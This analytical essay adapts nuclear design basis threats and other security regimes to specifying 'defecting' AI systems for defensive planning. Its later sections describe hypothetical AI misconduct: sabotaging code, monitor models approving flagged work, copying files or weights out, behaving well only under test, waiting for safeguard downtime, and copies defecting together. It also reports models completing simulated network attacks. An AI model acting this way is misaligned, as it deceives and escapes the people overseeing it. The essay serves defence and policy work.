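# Design basis threats as a model for specifying defecting AI systems

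## What a design basis threat is

A design basis threat (DBT) is a written description of the attacker that a protected facility must be able to defeat. The term comes from nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses civilian reactors and nuclear fuel plants, has kept such descriptions in its rules since 1979. The regulator, rather than the company that runs a reactor, decides how dangerous an attacker the company must prepare for, and judges the company's fences, guards and procedures against that description. A DBT specifies the "type, composition, and capabilities" of the adversary, according to the NRC's glossary entry *Design-basis threat (DBT)*.

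Organisations that run advanced AI systems face a similar problem. They give these systems access to source code, data and networks, and a system could use that access against them, so they have to decide how capable, well placed and numerous an adversary to prepare for. Nuclear regulators have spent more than four decades writing, applying, testing and revising specifications of roughly this kind, and other infrastructure sectors use variants of them.

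### The design basis in reactor engineering

The term "design basis" comes from safety engineering and has nothing to do with attackers. Engineers cannot build a reactor that withstands everything, so before construction the designer and the regulator specify a set of conditions that the plant must survive, and the designer must show by analysis that it would. This set is the plant's design basis, and by implication the plant need not withstand conditions outside it.

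For a water-cooled reactor, the standard example of a design basis accident is a sudden, complete break of the largest pipe in the cooling circuit. The designer assumes that this pipe breaks and that the most important single piece of emergency equipment fails to start, then calculates whether the remaining pumps keep the fuel cool enough. US rules limit the calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) and also limit how far the metal may oxidise. For earthquakes, the designer starts from the most severe one on record for the site and its surroundings, adds a margin because the records are short, and shows that the equipment needed for a safe shutdown keeps working through shaking of that strength.

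Engineers assume the pipe breaks, without predicting that it will, so that they can replace a question no one can answer ("is the plant safe?") with one they can settle by calculation ("do the tubes stay below 2,200 °F?"). They then work out pump sizes and generator start-up times from the assumed break. The analysis doesn't show that the plant would withstand anything worse, and engineers call such events beyond the design basis. A DBT applies the same method to security, with an attacker in place of the broken pipe.

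### Two threats, and who must meet each

The American DBTs stand in section 73.1 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, usually written 10 CFR 73.1. As of July 2026, the section, headed *Purpose and scope*, contains two of them. The first is radiological sabotage, an attack on a plant or its fuel that could expose the public to radiation. The second is theft or diversion of "formula quantities of strategic special nuclear material", which in practice means enough weapons-usable material to worry about. The material in question is plutonium, uranium-233, or uranium enriched to at least 20 percent in the isotope uranium-235, and the formula is

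grams = (grams of U-235) + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

with a threshold of 5,000 grams. Five kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium reach it, and so do two kilograms of plutonium.

The threat a facility must defend against depends on what it holds. The NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the notice explaining the current wording, sets out the main cases.

| Facility | Sabotage threat | Theft threat |
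|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | Yes | No |
| Fuel plants holding formula quantities ("Category I") | Yes | Yes |
| Research and test reactors | No | No |
| Spent fuel storage under a general licence | Yes, minus the waterborne bomb | No |

Power reactors are exempt from the theft threat because their spent fuel is large, hot and so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it. The exemption for research reactors is harder to defend. Two commenters objected that some of them held weapons-usable uranium in Category I amounts and should have to protect it like any other Category I site. The Commission replied that most research reactors hold limited quantities in forms that are hard to disperse, and that those still using weapons-usable uranium were due to switch to less enriched fuel. This is a fair answer for research reactors in general, but the objection was about the ones with Category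 I amounts.

A 2005 case shows how the boundary works. The NRC let Duke Energy test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at its Catawba power plant. The plutonium technically amounted to a formula quantity, so the theft threat would have applied to a power reactor. NRC staff exempted the plant from several of the security requirements that come with that threat because each assembly was over 12 feet long, weighed about 1,500 pounds and contained less than six percent plutonium. A thief would have needed a large amount of the fuel and an elaborate process to extract the plutonium.

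### 10 CFR 73.1, element by element

The legal wording of the two threats is nearly the same. Each has five elements: an external assault, an internal threat, a land vehicle bomb, a waterborne vehicle bomb and a cyber attack.

Most of the text describes the external assault, which may be an open violent attack, an entry by stealth, or a deception, and may include diversions. The attacking force must be capable of operating "in each of the following modes": one group through one entry point, several groups through several entry points, groups combined with lone individuals, or individuals who each enter by a separate route. The draft rule used the phrase "one or more teams". Commenters pointed to a 2005 licensing board decision that had found this sort of phrase ambiguous, since a company could read "or" as a choice and prepare for only a single team. The NRC did not quite concede the point,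 but it rewrote the sentence with "each" so that a plan that works against only one mode is inadequate. It also dropped the older expressions "several persons" and "small group" as too subjective.

The force then has five attributes:

- Its members are well trained, including in military skills. They are dedicated and "willing to kill or be killed", and know enough to pick out the equipment or locations that matter. A guard force therefore cannot count on fear of death to turn attackers back, and the plant cannot count on an attacker's ignorance of its layout.
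- It has inside help, which may be passive (handing over information), active (opening doors, disabling alarms, joining the fight), or both.
- It has suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and good accuracy at long range.
- It carries equipment by hand, including incapacitating agents, and explosives for breaking in or for destroying parts of the plant.
- It has land and water vehicles that can bring people and equipment close to the vital areas.

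Small changes of wording in this list had large effects on what a company must prepare for. Until 2007 the weapons clause read "up to and including" automatic weapons, which made them the upper limit. The NRC shortened the phrase to "including", so automatic weapons are now only an example. The clause on inside help used to refer to "a knowledgeable individual". The NRC removed the word "individual", so the clause no longer limits inside help to one person.

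The Commission also had to decide who counts as an insider. One commenter wanted the list to cover National Guard troops and emergency responders. The Commission refused because these people are not part of the company's workforce, do not fall under the NRC's authority and have no unescorted access to the protected area. The NRC would treat an attacker who had infiltrated a responding police unit as an external adversary using deception. Whether someone is an insider thus depends on who screens them and who controls their access, rather than on whether they are physically at the site.

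The next element after the external assault is the internal threat, which the current text describes only as "an internal threat". Unlike the inside help described above, it involves an insider acting without any outside assault. Earlier versions mentioned an employee "in any position", and the theft threat also covered a conspiracy among insiders. The current wording covers one person or several, but the public text doesn't specify what access, skill or patience to assume. This is awkward for applying the model to AI, because the internal threat is the element closest to the AI case and has the least public detail.

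The two vehicle bombs, one arriving by land and one by water, may each coincide with an external assault. The text gives no size for either bomb. The fifth element is only the phrase "a cyber attack", but the NRC explained it in its 2007 notice. It meant the ability to exploit weaknesses in a site's computers and communications to alter or destroy data and code, lock people out of systems, or stop computers and the equipment they control. The NRC applied this to inside as well as outside adversaries. The Commission chose to leave attack from the air off the list.

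The NRC describes the DBTs as performance-based, meaning that each company works out a defensive strategy for its site, writes it into security, contingency and training plans, and submits these for the agency's approval. The Commission rejected a commenter's argument that every plant is unique and needs its own threat. It kept one threat for all comparable plants and left the differences between sites to the plans. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), an NRC proposal to replace many prescriptive security rules with performance criteria, still describes the physical protection rules as protecting against the two DBTs.

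### The public text and the numbers behind it

10 CFR 73.1 does not specify how many attackers a plant must defeat, what they carry, or how large the truck bomb is. The NRC keeps these details, called the adversary characteristics, in separate documents that contain classified or otherwise protected information. It draws them largely from intelligence and shows them only to cleared people who need them. If it published the number of attackers, a would-be attacker would learn how large a force the plant is prepared to defeat.

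Legally, the public rule contains every binding requirement, and the adversary characteristics documents are guidance on how to comply. This lets the NRC change a number when the threat changes without amending the rule, as long as the new number stays within the scope of the public text. Citizens' groups and industry both objected. Some commenters called the arrangement secret rulemaking because the agency had shown the draft documents to the industry's trade body and to two states, New Jersey and Illinois, while the public had to comment without them. Industry commenters wanted the documents incorporated into the rule by reference, so that the details could not change without a formal process. The Commission rejected both complaints. It said that members of the public had been able to comment on attacker numbers and weapons without the secret details, and that incorporating the documents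 might force their disclosure. It agreed that each future change would need a documented evaluation.

The reply may well be legally right, but it doesn't resolve the critics' practical worry. Suppose one version of the secret document assumed five attackers and another assumed fifteen (both figures are invented). Both versions would fit the public wording, but they would lead to very different guard forces. Outsiders can argue about which kinds of attack belong in the rule, but they have to trust the agency and the people it has cleared to judge whether the threat level is high enough.

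### Forecasts, lists and risk estimates

The NRC describes a DBT as a composite of features selected from the whole threat environment, and no existing group has to match it. The definition does not include the attackers' identity, sponsorship or nationality. Because a DBT does not forecast attacks, twenty years without an attack would not show that it was wrong, just as a pipe that never breaks does not show that the emergency pumps were a mistake.

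The rule mostly sets out capabilities instead of listing attacks, and planners and exercise teams use these to compose scenarios for a given site. This has an advantage over a list, because a company cannot tick off the items one by one and stop thinking. One commenter complained that the draft did not protect against every conceivable attack, such as a large explosive launched from a boat, clogged water intakes, or a bomb dropped into a spent fuel pool. The NRC answered that it did not intend the DBTs to be "worst case" scenarios or to cover everything conceivable, because "there is no theoretical limit" to the scenarios people can think up. Its staff look at tactics that potential adversaries have used, discussed or trained for.

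The difference from a risk estimate is easiest to see in the usual formula, in which risk is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the damage:

R = P(attack) × P(success | attack) × C

A DBT specifies the attacker, assumes that an attack happens, and requires its chance of success to be small, to a degree of confidence the regulator states separately. The DBT does not describe the consequences of an attack. When a commenter complained that the draft ignored long-lasting fires, the NRC replied that a fire is the result of an attack, not a characteristic of the attacker. Planners consider weaknesses in a plant's design later, when they work out its target sets, the combinations of equipment whose loss would together produce the disaster. Because a DBT leaves out the probability of an attack, it can be used where no one has good figures for that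 probability, but it cannot show whether the next million dollars would do more good if spent on guards or on something else.

### The defecting AI system

A defecting AI system is one that uses the access its operators gave it against their interests. A coding agent might insert a hidden flaw into the software it maintains. A model that screens other models' work might approve work it should flag, and an assistant with access to a company's servers might copy files off them without permission.

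Most of the external assault in 10 CFR 73.1 has no counterpart for a deployed AI system. Much of a plant's defence consists of making entry slow and easy to detect, but the AI system already has inside access. Its operators issued its credentials, and its ordinary work involves handling the code, the file structure and perhaps the logs that reviewers rely on. The elements that carry over are inside help, the internal threat and the cyber attack. The distinction between passive and active help also applies, since a system could help an outside attacker passively by leaking information or actively by switching off the alarm.

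An AI model differs from a human insider in ways that both help and hinder the defender. Nuclear operators check a worker's criminal history before granting unescorted access. An AI model has no comparable record, but its operators can run thousands of tests on it, record all its outputs, and withdraw its permissions in seconds, and no employer can do all that to an employee. However, prison and loss of pay have no obvious equivalent for a model. It can also be unclear whether a model counts as an insider, a problem the NRC had with the National Guard. If a company uses a model that another firm trained and hosts, the company controls what the model can touch but did not screen it, so the two tests that the NRC could apply together, control and screening, give different answers.

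Defection is better treated as an attack than as an ordinary software failure because an adversary can choose when to act. Suppose a safeguard is down for one hour in every thousand. A fault that occurs at a random moment has a 1/1000 chance of coinciding with that downtime. An adversary who can see when the safeguard is down can wait for that hour, which raises the probability to nearly one. Adversaries also make reliability testing less informative. A pump behaves on the test bench much as it does in service, but an adversary that recognises a test can behave well until it is over, so failure rates measured under test may be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

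None of this requires a view on whether an AI system has intentions in the full human sense. It is enough that the system's actions depend on where the defences are weak and whether anyone is watching. A DBT doesn't depend on motive either, as shown by its omission of the attackers' identity and sponsorship.

Numbers raise a further difficulty. A company may run thousands of copies of one model, and it may use some copies to check others. Correlated defection is the case in which many AI systems defect together because they share a model, training or a signal. Reactor engineers know a milder form of this as common-cause failure, and one of their simplest tools for it, the beta-factor model, shows what is at stake. Let each of two safeguards fail with probability p, and let a fraction β of those failures come from a cause that takes out both at once. Then

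P(both fail) ≈ ((1 − β)p)² + βp

With p = 0.01 and no shared cause (β = 0), both safeguards fail once in 10,000 trials. With β = 0.1 they both fail about 11 times in 10,000, and with β = 1 they both fail once in 100, so the second safeguard adds nothing. Human conspirators have to find and recruit each other, and anyone they approach might report them to the security office. Identical copies of a model might need no contact, because the same circumstances could produce the same behaviour in each. The size of β for real AI systems is an empirical question, and different tasks and instructions may make copies behave differently. Using copies of one model also has an advantage for the defender, because catching one copy defecting is strong evidence about the rest.

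An AI system may also be able to learn its defenders' assumptions. Developers train models on large amounts of public text, which could include a published account of how much capability the defenders assume and what they watch for. The reason for keeping numbers secret in the nuclear case applies here too, but here the adversary may be working inside the organisation that holds the document.

An AI threat statement is a written list of the capabilities, access and numbers a defender must assume a defecting AI system has. Its drafter could copy the form of 10 CFR 73.1 in an afternoon, but it is much less clear whether the work behind that form can be done for AI. The drafter would have to find evidence about an adversary that may not yet have acted, decide how capable an adversary to assume, test defences against a stand-in, and revise the statement as fast as AI systems change. The drafter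 also needs to know what protection is left if a real system turns out to be more capable than the statement assumes.

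## Choosing the form: one adversary, graded levels or the owner's own assessment

The NRC writes one sabotage threat for all power reactors. Some other regulators set several levels and assign each site to one, and others leave the owner to work out who might attack. This choice determines who judges the adversary's strength and how much that judgement may vary between sites.

### One adversary for every site

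A single adversary suits US power reactors because they are few and alike. The country has some fifty plant sites, and successful sabotage at any of them could expose the public to radiation. The NRC has to define the attacker's strength only once. A company cannot argue that its plant should prepare for a weaker attacker because the area is quiet, and inspectors comparing two plants know that both had to prepare for the same force.

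A single adversary works badly when sites differ, because the threat either applies to a site or doesn't. The NRC exempted research reactors altogether, and for the plutonium assemblies at Catawba it waived requirements one at a time. Each attacker the regulator adds also means every plant must pay for more guards, even where they would achieve little, so the regulator has a reason to keep the number of attackers low.

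### Levels graded by what a site holds

The US Department of Energy (DOE) runs the country's nuclear weapons complex, whose sites range from a plant that assembles warheads to laboratories with small samples of plutonium. Its threat policy, whose details are classified, matches the strength of the assumed attackers to what each site holds. DOE called the policy Graded Security Protection from 2008 to 2016, then returned to the name design basis threat.

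DOE categorizes nuclear material by its quantity and how easily it could be turned into a weapon. An assembled weapon always falls in Category I, the highest. Pure plutonium metal reaches Category I at 2 kilograms, and plutonium in high-grade compounds such as oxide at 6 kilograms, because a thief would have to process the compound first. A site manager could keep each store just below a threshold, so DOE has a "roll-up" rule. If a site keeps 1.5 kilograms of plutonium metal in each of two buildings, and a thief could plausibly collect both in one raid, the site has to protect them as a Category I quantity.

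The Interagency Security Committee, which President Clinton set up after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, uses the same threat descriptions for every civilian federal building and grades the protection instead. Its restricted *Design-Basis Threat Report* describes attacks such as a vehicle bomb or a gunman in the lobby. Officials score a building from 1 to 4 on each of five factors: the importance of its mission, its symbolic value, the number of people in it, its size, and the threat to the agencies it houses. A total of 5 to 7 makes it Level I, 8 to 12 Level II, 13 to 17 Level III and 18 to 20 Level IV. Officials may move the result by one level for circumstances that the scores miss, and they keep Level V for exceptional sites. A committee of the building's tenants, who would pay for the matching protection, then decides whether to fund it or formally accept the risk of going without.

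The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which the Department of Homeland Security issued in 2007, graded the facilities themselves. Sites had to report holding more than a set quantity of any of about 300 chemicals. The department then judged how much harm an attacker could do by releasing, stealing or sabotaging the chemicals, and placed the high-risk sites in four tiers. Tens of thousands of sites reported, and the department assigned about 3,200 to a tier. Higher tiers had to meet stricter performance standards, but the law barred the department from rejecting a security plan solely because it lacked a particular measure. Most of the public argument concerned the reporting thresholds. Industry and universities got common substances such as acetone and urea off the list, while environmental groups complained that the 2,500-pound threshold for chlorine was too high.

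Congress never made this programme permanent. In January 2019 it extended the department's authority one day before the deadline, and on 28 July 2023 it let the authority lapse. The department could no longer require reports, inspect sites, enforce security plans, or check workers' names against the terrorist watch list. Sites could still keep their guards and fences. A graded scheme depends on someone having the power to assign sites to tiers, and after the lapse nobody could place a new site in a tier or move an existing one whose stocks had grown.

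### The owner's own assessment

In the early hours of 16 April 2013, someone cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation, which the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs outside San Jose, California. One or more gunmen then fired at the transformers from outside the fence for more than 19 minutes, according to Huntress's *NERC CIP-014 Standard Explained*. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* (2018) reports that the rifle was .30 calibre and that the shooting disabled the critical 500-kilovolt substation. Seventeen transformers leaked cooling oil and overheated, and repairs cost more than $15 million, but grid operators avoided a major blackout by routing power around the site. More than a year later investigators had no suspect, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Sniper Spurs Substation Standards* cites as further evidence of careful planning.

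In March 2014 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid, ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the non-profit that writes the grid's rules, to write a security standard. FERC approved the standard, CIP-014, that November. It covers owners of transmission substations at 500 kilovolts or more, and of some between 200 and 499. The owner identifies which of its stations could set off cascading failures if an attacker disabled them, and an outside party checks the list. For each listed station, the owner then assesses the threats and writes a security plan, and an outside party reviews both. CIP-014 doesn't specify how many attackers to expect or what they carry.

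Leaving the threat assessment to owners makes sense where the ground matters as much as the attacker. A utility's engineers know which hillside overlooks which transformer, and a national specification would not include that detail. But two owners with similar stations can settle on very different attackers, and SecurityInfoWatch considered it hard to judge which sites should prepare for another attack like Metcalf. In December 2015 the industry's information-sharing centre ratified a common design basis threat for the electricity sector, according to the Congressional Research Service. Owners may use it in their assessments, but the centre has no part in enforcing CIP-014.

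CIP-014 also leaves out small substations, such as the 69-kilovolt one in Utah where a rifle attack in September 2016 reportedly cut power to 13,000 rural customers for up to eight hours. In *Loopholes in Grid Physical Security Identified*, the campaign group Secure the Grid uses government incident reports to count 245 physical attacks on the grid between October 2015 and the end of 2019. The count doesn't separate sites covered by the standard from the rest, so it is weak evidence of whether CIP-014 works where it applies.

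Auditors can more easily check that an owner has done an assessment than that it assumes a strong enough attacker. By February 2018 NERC had audited about 45 percent of the owners with critical stations and had reported 19 cases of non-compliance, none of them serious so far, with 11 still under review. In December 2022, after a rise in attacks, FERC ordered a study of whether the standard covered the right sites, whether its risk assessments were adequate, and whether every station should have a minimum level of protection (NERC, 2025). NERC replied that the assessments needed more consistency and technical rigour, but it did not recommend a common minimum. Panellists at a joint conference opposed a mandatory one, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-014* coverage. Work on a successor, CIP-014-4, began with a comment round in July 2023. It was on the agenda of NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual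 Meeting* (2026) in June, and at the end of July the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2026) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, still listed it as proposed.

### RAND's five levels of attacker

AI security already has a counterpart to each of these forms. The graded one comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, which covers the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. The report sorts attacking operations into five operational capacity levels, OC1 to OC5. Each level covers operations "roughly less capable than or comparable to" a reference type of operation.

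| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise and money | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access |
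| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied skills, including spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, and state help such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access built up over decades |

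Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five attackers. To decide which defences belong at each level, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. With the experts' help, they scored how feasible each method was for each attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defence against a given method belongs to the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on it. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two strongest attackers, OC4 and OC5, whose scores are therefore less certain.

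The scale assumes that attackers differ along one dimension, with each level able to do everything the levels below it can. Insiders already fit this assumption poorly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that they are grouped with criminal gangs in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

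A defecting AI system is even harder to place on the OC scale. Ten professionals working for four months put in about 850 working days. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each does the work of one professional, they match that total in less than a day. Copies may duplicate one another's work, which would reduce their effective labour, but labour and time would clearly no longer be scarce in the way the scale assumes. The same system has no legal cover, no officers who can bribe or threaten staff, and no way through a locked door. It could be well above OC3 in labour, level with an insider in access, and below a petty criminal in physical reach. A single OC number would hide these differences. Rating the system OC3 because it is an insider, for example, would understate its labour and overstate its physical reach.

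RAND's scale also has gaps. The 2024 report covers theft, so it leaves out a model that covertly sabotages the software it writes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extend the method to research secrets, treat AI tools as a possible source of leaks. A coding assistant with broad access might show users material they are not cleared to see, and an attacker might poison training data so that a model reveals secrets when triggered. They call their framework descriptive, meaning that it sets out what an organisation would need to stop a given attacker but not which attacker it ought to stop. The chemical rules settled that question with reporting thresholds and a department that assigned the tiers.

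### The SL5 Standard

A task force of security engineers and AI developers' staff has written a standard for Security Level 5 (SL5), the top of RAND's scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) specifies one primary adversary, the top-priority operations of the world's most cyber-capable institutions, comparable to 1,000 experts who spend years on the job with up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI developers to be able to reach this protection by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice falls short of SL5.

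The draft prescribes a network with no outside connections. Inside it, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models, run only tested and signed code, and have a physical limit on how much data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues also describe AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out as a "distinct form of insider threat". They say the defences against states overlap substantially with those against such models, and leave measures specific to misaligned AI to future revisions.

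Defences designed for people work well against a model trying to escape but poorly against sabotage. A cap on outgoing data slows a model trying to copy its own weights just as it slows a spy, and neither can raise the cap by persuasion. Sabotage needs no outside connection, because the model does its damage in the code or experiments the organisation has asked it to produce. The draft's main defence against human insiders, five grades of vetting that go up to interviews with the person and their referees, does not apply to a model.

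The delay could also cause problems. This first version concentrates on items that organisations must plan years ahead, such as buildings and chips. The rules for buildings already depend on whether the planner worries only about stolen weights and keys or also about sabotage and "autonomy threats". An organisation that builds only to prevent theft may have the wrong facility when the measures against its own models arrive.

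### Statements and lists that developers fill in themselves

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to the electricity model. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must define a security goal that specifies which threat actors their protections are meant to stop. The goal has to cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other actors the company expects, and it must take account of what the company's models can do now and are likely to be able to do soon. The code's security objectives classify a model that copies itself out or commits sabotage as a kind of insider threat, so major developers have already signed a document that includes this category. But each company decides how strong an adversary to assume, and developers have used that freedom to leave some attackers out.

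In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) list threats, from poisoned training data to flaws in server firmware, without grading the attackers. Under insider threats, they note in one sentence that the autonomy of AI agents makes them "insiders" as well. The draft covers only a data centre's computing environment and leaves the building, supply chain and staff to other work. Private companies don't have to follow it.

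Two of its recommendations bear on defection. Guo and Tomlinson want a person to approve critical actions, such as deploying a model, which would place a human between a defecting system and some of the worst outcomes. They also recommend "zero trust", which means verifying identity and permission afresh for every request. That helps against stolen passwords and keeps a model within its permissions, but a defecting model that misuses access it legitimately holds would pass every such check. A company can use a list like this to check for omissions, but not to judge when its protection is enough, because the list doesn't specify an attacker to measure that protection against.

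### Which form fits AI systems in many organisations

The same model could draft letters for a clinic's staff to read and send, change the code of a bank's payment system, and maintain the software an AI developer uses to monitor other models. If a regulator specified a single adversary for all three, the clinic would pay for defences it doesn't need, or the developer would prepare for too weak an adversary.

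The owner's own assessment has the opposite problem. A clinic knows far less about the model than the company that trained it and cannot test it for covert behaviour, whereas a utility knows its hillsides better than any regulator. The model also has the same abilities at all three organisations, while a gunman's skill might vary with the neighbourhood.

Graded levels fit best, provided that the specification separates what the model can do from what its deployment allows. The developer, or a public body that tests models, can describe the model's abilities once for all organisations. The grade then depends on the deployment: which systems the model can change, whether a person checks the result first, what tools it has, and how many copies run at once. Tools and the number of copies count as part of the deployment because the organisation chooses them, and because a model with a command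 line and a thousand copies is a stronger adversary than the same model in a chat window. Organisations would still assess for themselves which of their systems could cause the damage, as CIP-014 owners do, but they would no longer choose the adversary.

Grading AI deployments requires an equivalent of DOE's roll-up rule. If forty departments of a company each give the same model modest access, each might correctly rate itself low, but the company should add up the access because correlated defection could use all of it at once. The same problem arises across companies. Ten thousand firms that use the same model could each correctly judge their own possible loss to be small while the total was large. Only the developer, the cloud provider or a government can see that total, which is a strong reason not to leave the grading to each owner.

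### Whether it must bind

Electric utilities had been refining voluntary security practices for at least 15 years before FERC approved a mandatory standard, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*. After the Metcalf attack, critics said that PG&E and other utilities had given physical security little central organisation or support. Spending then rose. Xcel Energy's security staff grew from 47 to 63 between 2014 and 2017, and the Western Area Power Administration's physical security costs nearly tripled from 2013 to 2017. The Congressional Research Service could not tell how much of the change came from the rule and how much from alarm over the attack, so this is only moderate evidence for mandatory standards.

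The argument from incentives is stronger. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that each further layer of protection costs a firm much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to the rest of society. The paper makes this point about state attackers, but it also applies to defection wherever the damage would fall outside the firm. A firm that grades its own deployments also saves money by grading them low.

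In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear and chemical sites, and compared four ways to govern AI developers. They rate government-enforced standards high on both security and compliance, but expect them to burden industry most. They rate pure self-regulation low on both, but expect it to burden industry least. They place two schemes between these extremes. One authorises developers to sell to federal agencies, but reaches only firms that want that business. The other is an industry-run certificate, which risks weak standards because firms can decline to join. The ratings are the researchers' judgements from case studies and interviews, and they think the choice depends on how much harm one expects from AI.

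For defecting systems, that condition suggests that the upper grades should be legally binding, because a failure there could hurt people who had no say in the deployment. These grades would cover developers whose models work on other models, and operators who let AI systems change critical infrastructure without review. At the lower grades, contracts could impose most of the requirements, since developers already set terms of use for their customers and could include a deployment's grade in them. The law would need to define the duty, the grading rule and the regulator's right to inspect. The details of the adversary could go in guidance, as the NRC's do.

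A legislature should also avoid giving the scheme an expiry date like the one that ended the chemical tiers. A duty to review the specification every few years would make lawmakers re-examine the programme just as an expiry date does, but inspections would not stop if a vote ran late.

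## Gathering evidence about the adversary

Once a regulator has settled the form of its specification, it has to decide how strong the adversary should be. Nuclear officials start with a threat assessment, gathering and evaluating evidence on who might attack, what they could do and what they intend. They then base the DBT on the results.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) gives governments a voluntary, step-by-step method for assessing threats, including both physical and computer attacks.

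### How nuclear officials assess a threat

The government puts one agency in charge and brings in every other body that might have useful information, including the intelligence services, police, customs, armed forces and nuclear regulator. They pool secret intelligence with incident reports from operators, international databases and the press. They also look at attacks on other critical infrastructure as possible analogues. The IAEA warns against relying on a single source. It also warns that security designed only for known threats might fail against later ones, so officials should consider credible capabilities that no adversary has yet demonstrated.

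Officials then judge how credible each item is. The IAEA tells them to consider whether the source is trustworthy and whether it has the technical expertise to be right. For example, an honest night guard who reports a military drone over the fence may not be able to tell it from other drones. Police and intelligence agencies attach a level of confidence to the information they supply, and officials consider it when deciding how to use the information. If officials reject a report, they may have to collect more information to fill the gap it leaves.

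For each adversary that remains, officials record information under about twenty headings, from funding to willingness to die, and judge motivation, intention and capability separately. Motivation is the reason an adversary might attack, such as money, ideology or a grudge. Intention is what the adversary aims to do, such as stealing material or sabotaging a plant. Capability covers the people, skills, tools and access it could use.

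Officials first screen adversaries by capability, asking whether each could cause radiological consequences that the state considers unacceptable. They ignore the site's existing security at this stage. If they dropped every attacker whom an existing barrier would stop, an operator could later remove the barrier because the DBT no longer mentioned those attackers. Officials then consider motivation and intention. They may drop an adversary that has neither, but the IAEA urges caution about dropping a highly capable one on this ground alone. They record why they dropped an adversary so that they can reconsider if new information undermines those reasons.

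Suppose a protest movement wants to shut down a reactor but has only bolt cutters and banners. Officials would drop it from the list at the capability stage. A smuggling gang with explosives, rifles and former soldiers would pass that stage, even if it had only ever sought money. Officials would then have to ask how good their evidence about its aims is and whether someone could pay it to attack, and they would probably keep it on the list.

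The IAEA applies similar reasoning to sites where an attack would do less harm. It advises governments to consider writing a DBT even for these sites if the assessment finds a highly capable adversary whose intention is unknown, or if the data are too poor to judge. Not knowing an adversary's intention is therefore a reason to write a specification, which is important for AI.

In the United States this work is continuous. The NRC's *Threat Assessment*, a web page last updated in 2020, describes a branch of the agency that follows terrorist tactics and keeps in regular contact with the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. An on-call team assesses every threat reported against a licensed site. The branch, whose analysis is mostly secret, gives the Commission a formal review every 12 months of whether the DBTs remain valid, and would notify it immediately if significant information cast doubt on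 them.

### Capability evidence: simulated network attacks

Evidence about capability is easier to get for AI models than for people. Testers can have a model attempt an attack as an exercise, as many times as they like, whereas police can't ask a suspected gang to demonstrate a break-in.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview.

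| Model | Results published | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |

Failed attempts often got far. The first version of Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The later version was also the first model to finish AISI's second network, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial control systems, and it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

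Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally able and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded in total, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37 percent of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. In any case a drafter may not need a precise rate if the adversary can try repeatedly. When each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

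1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.3 and ten copies of the model, the chance that at least one copy succeeds is about 97 percent. On a defended network the copies would do worse, because one failed attempt might raise an alarm that stops the others.

AISI's networks lacked alarms of this kind, active defenders and common defensive tools, and AISI didn't penalize models for actions that would normally trigger an alert. It also gave the models access to the network and told them to attack it. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but it can't say whether the model could do the same to well-defended ones.

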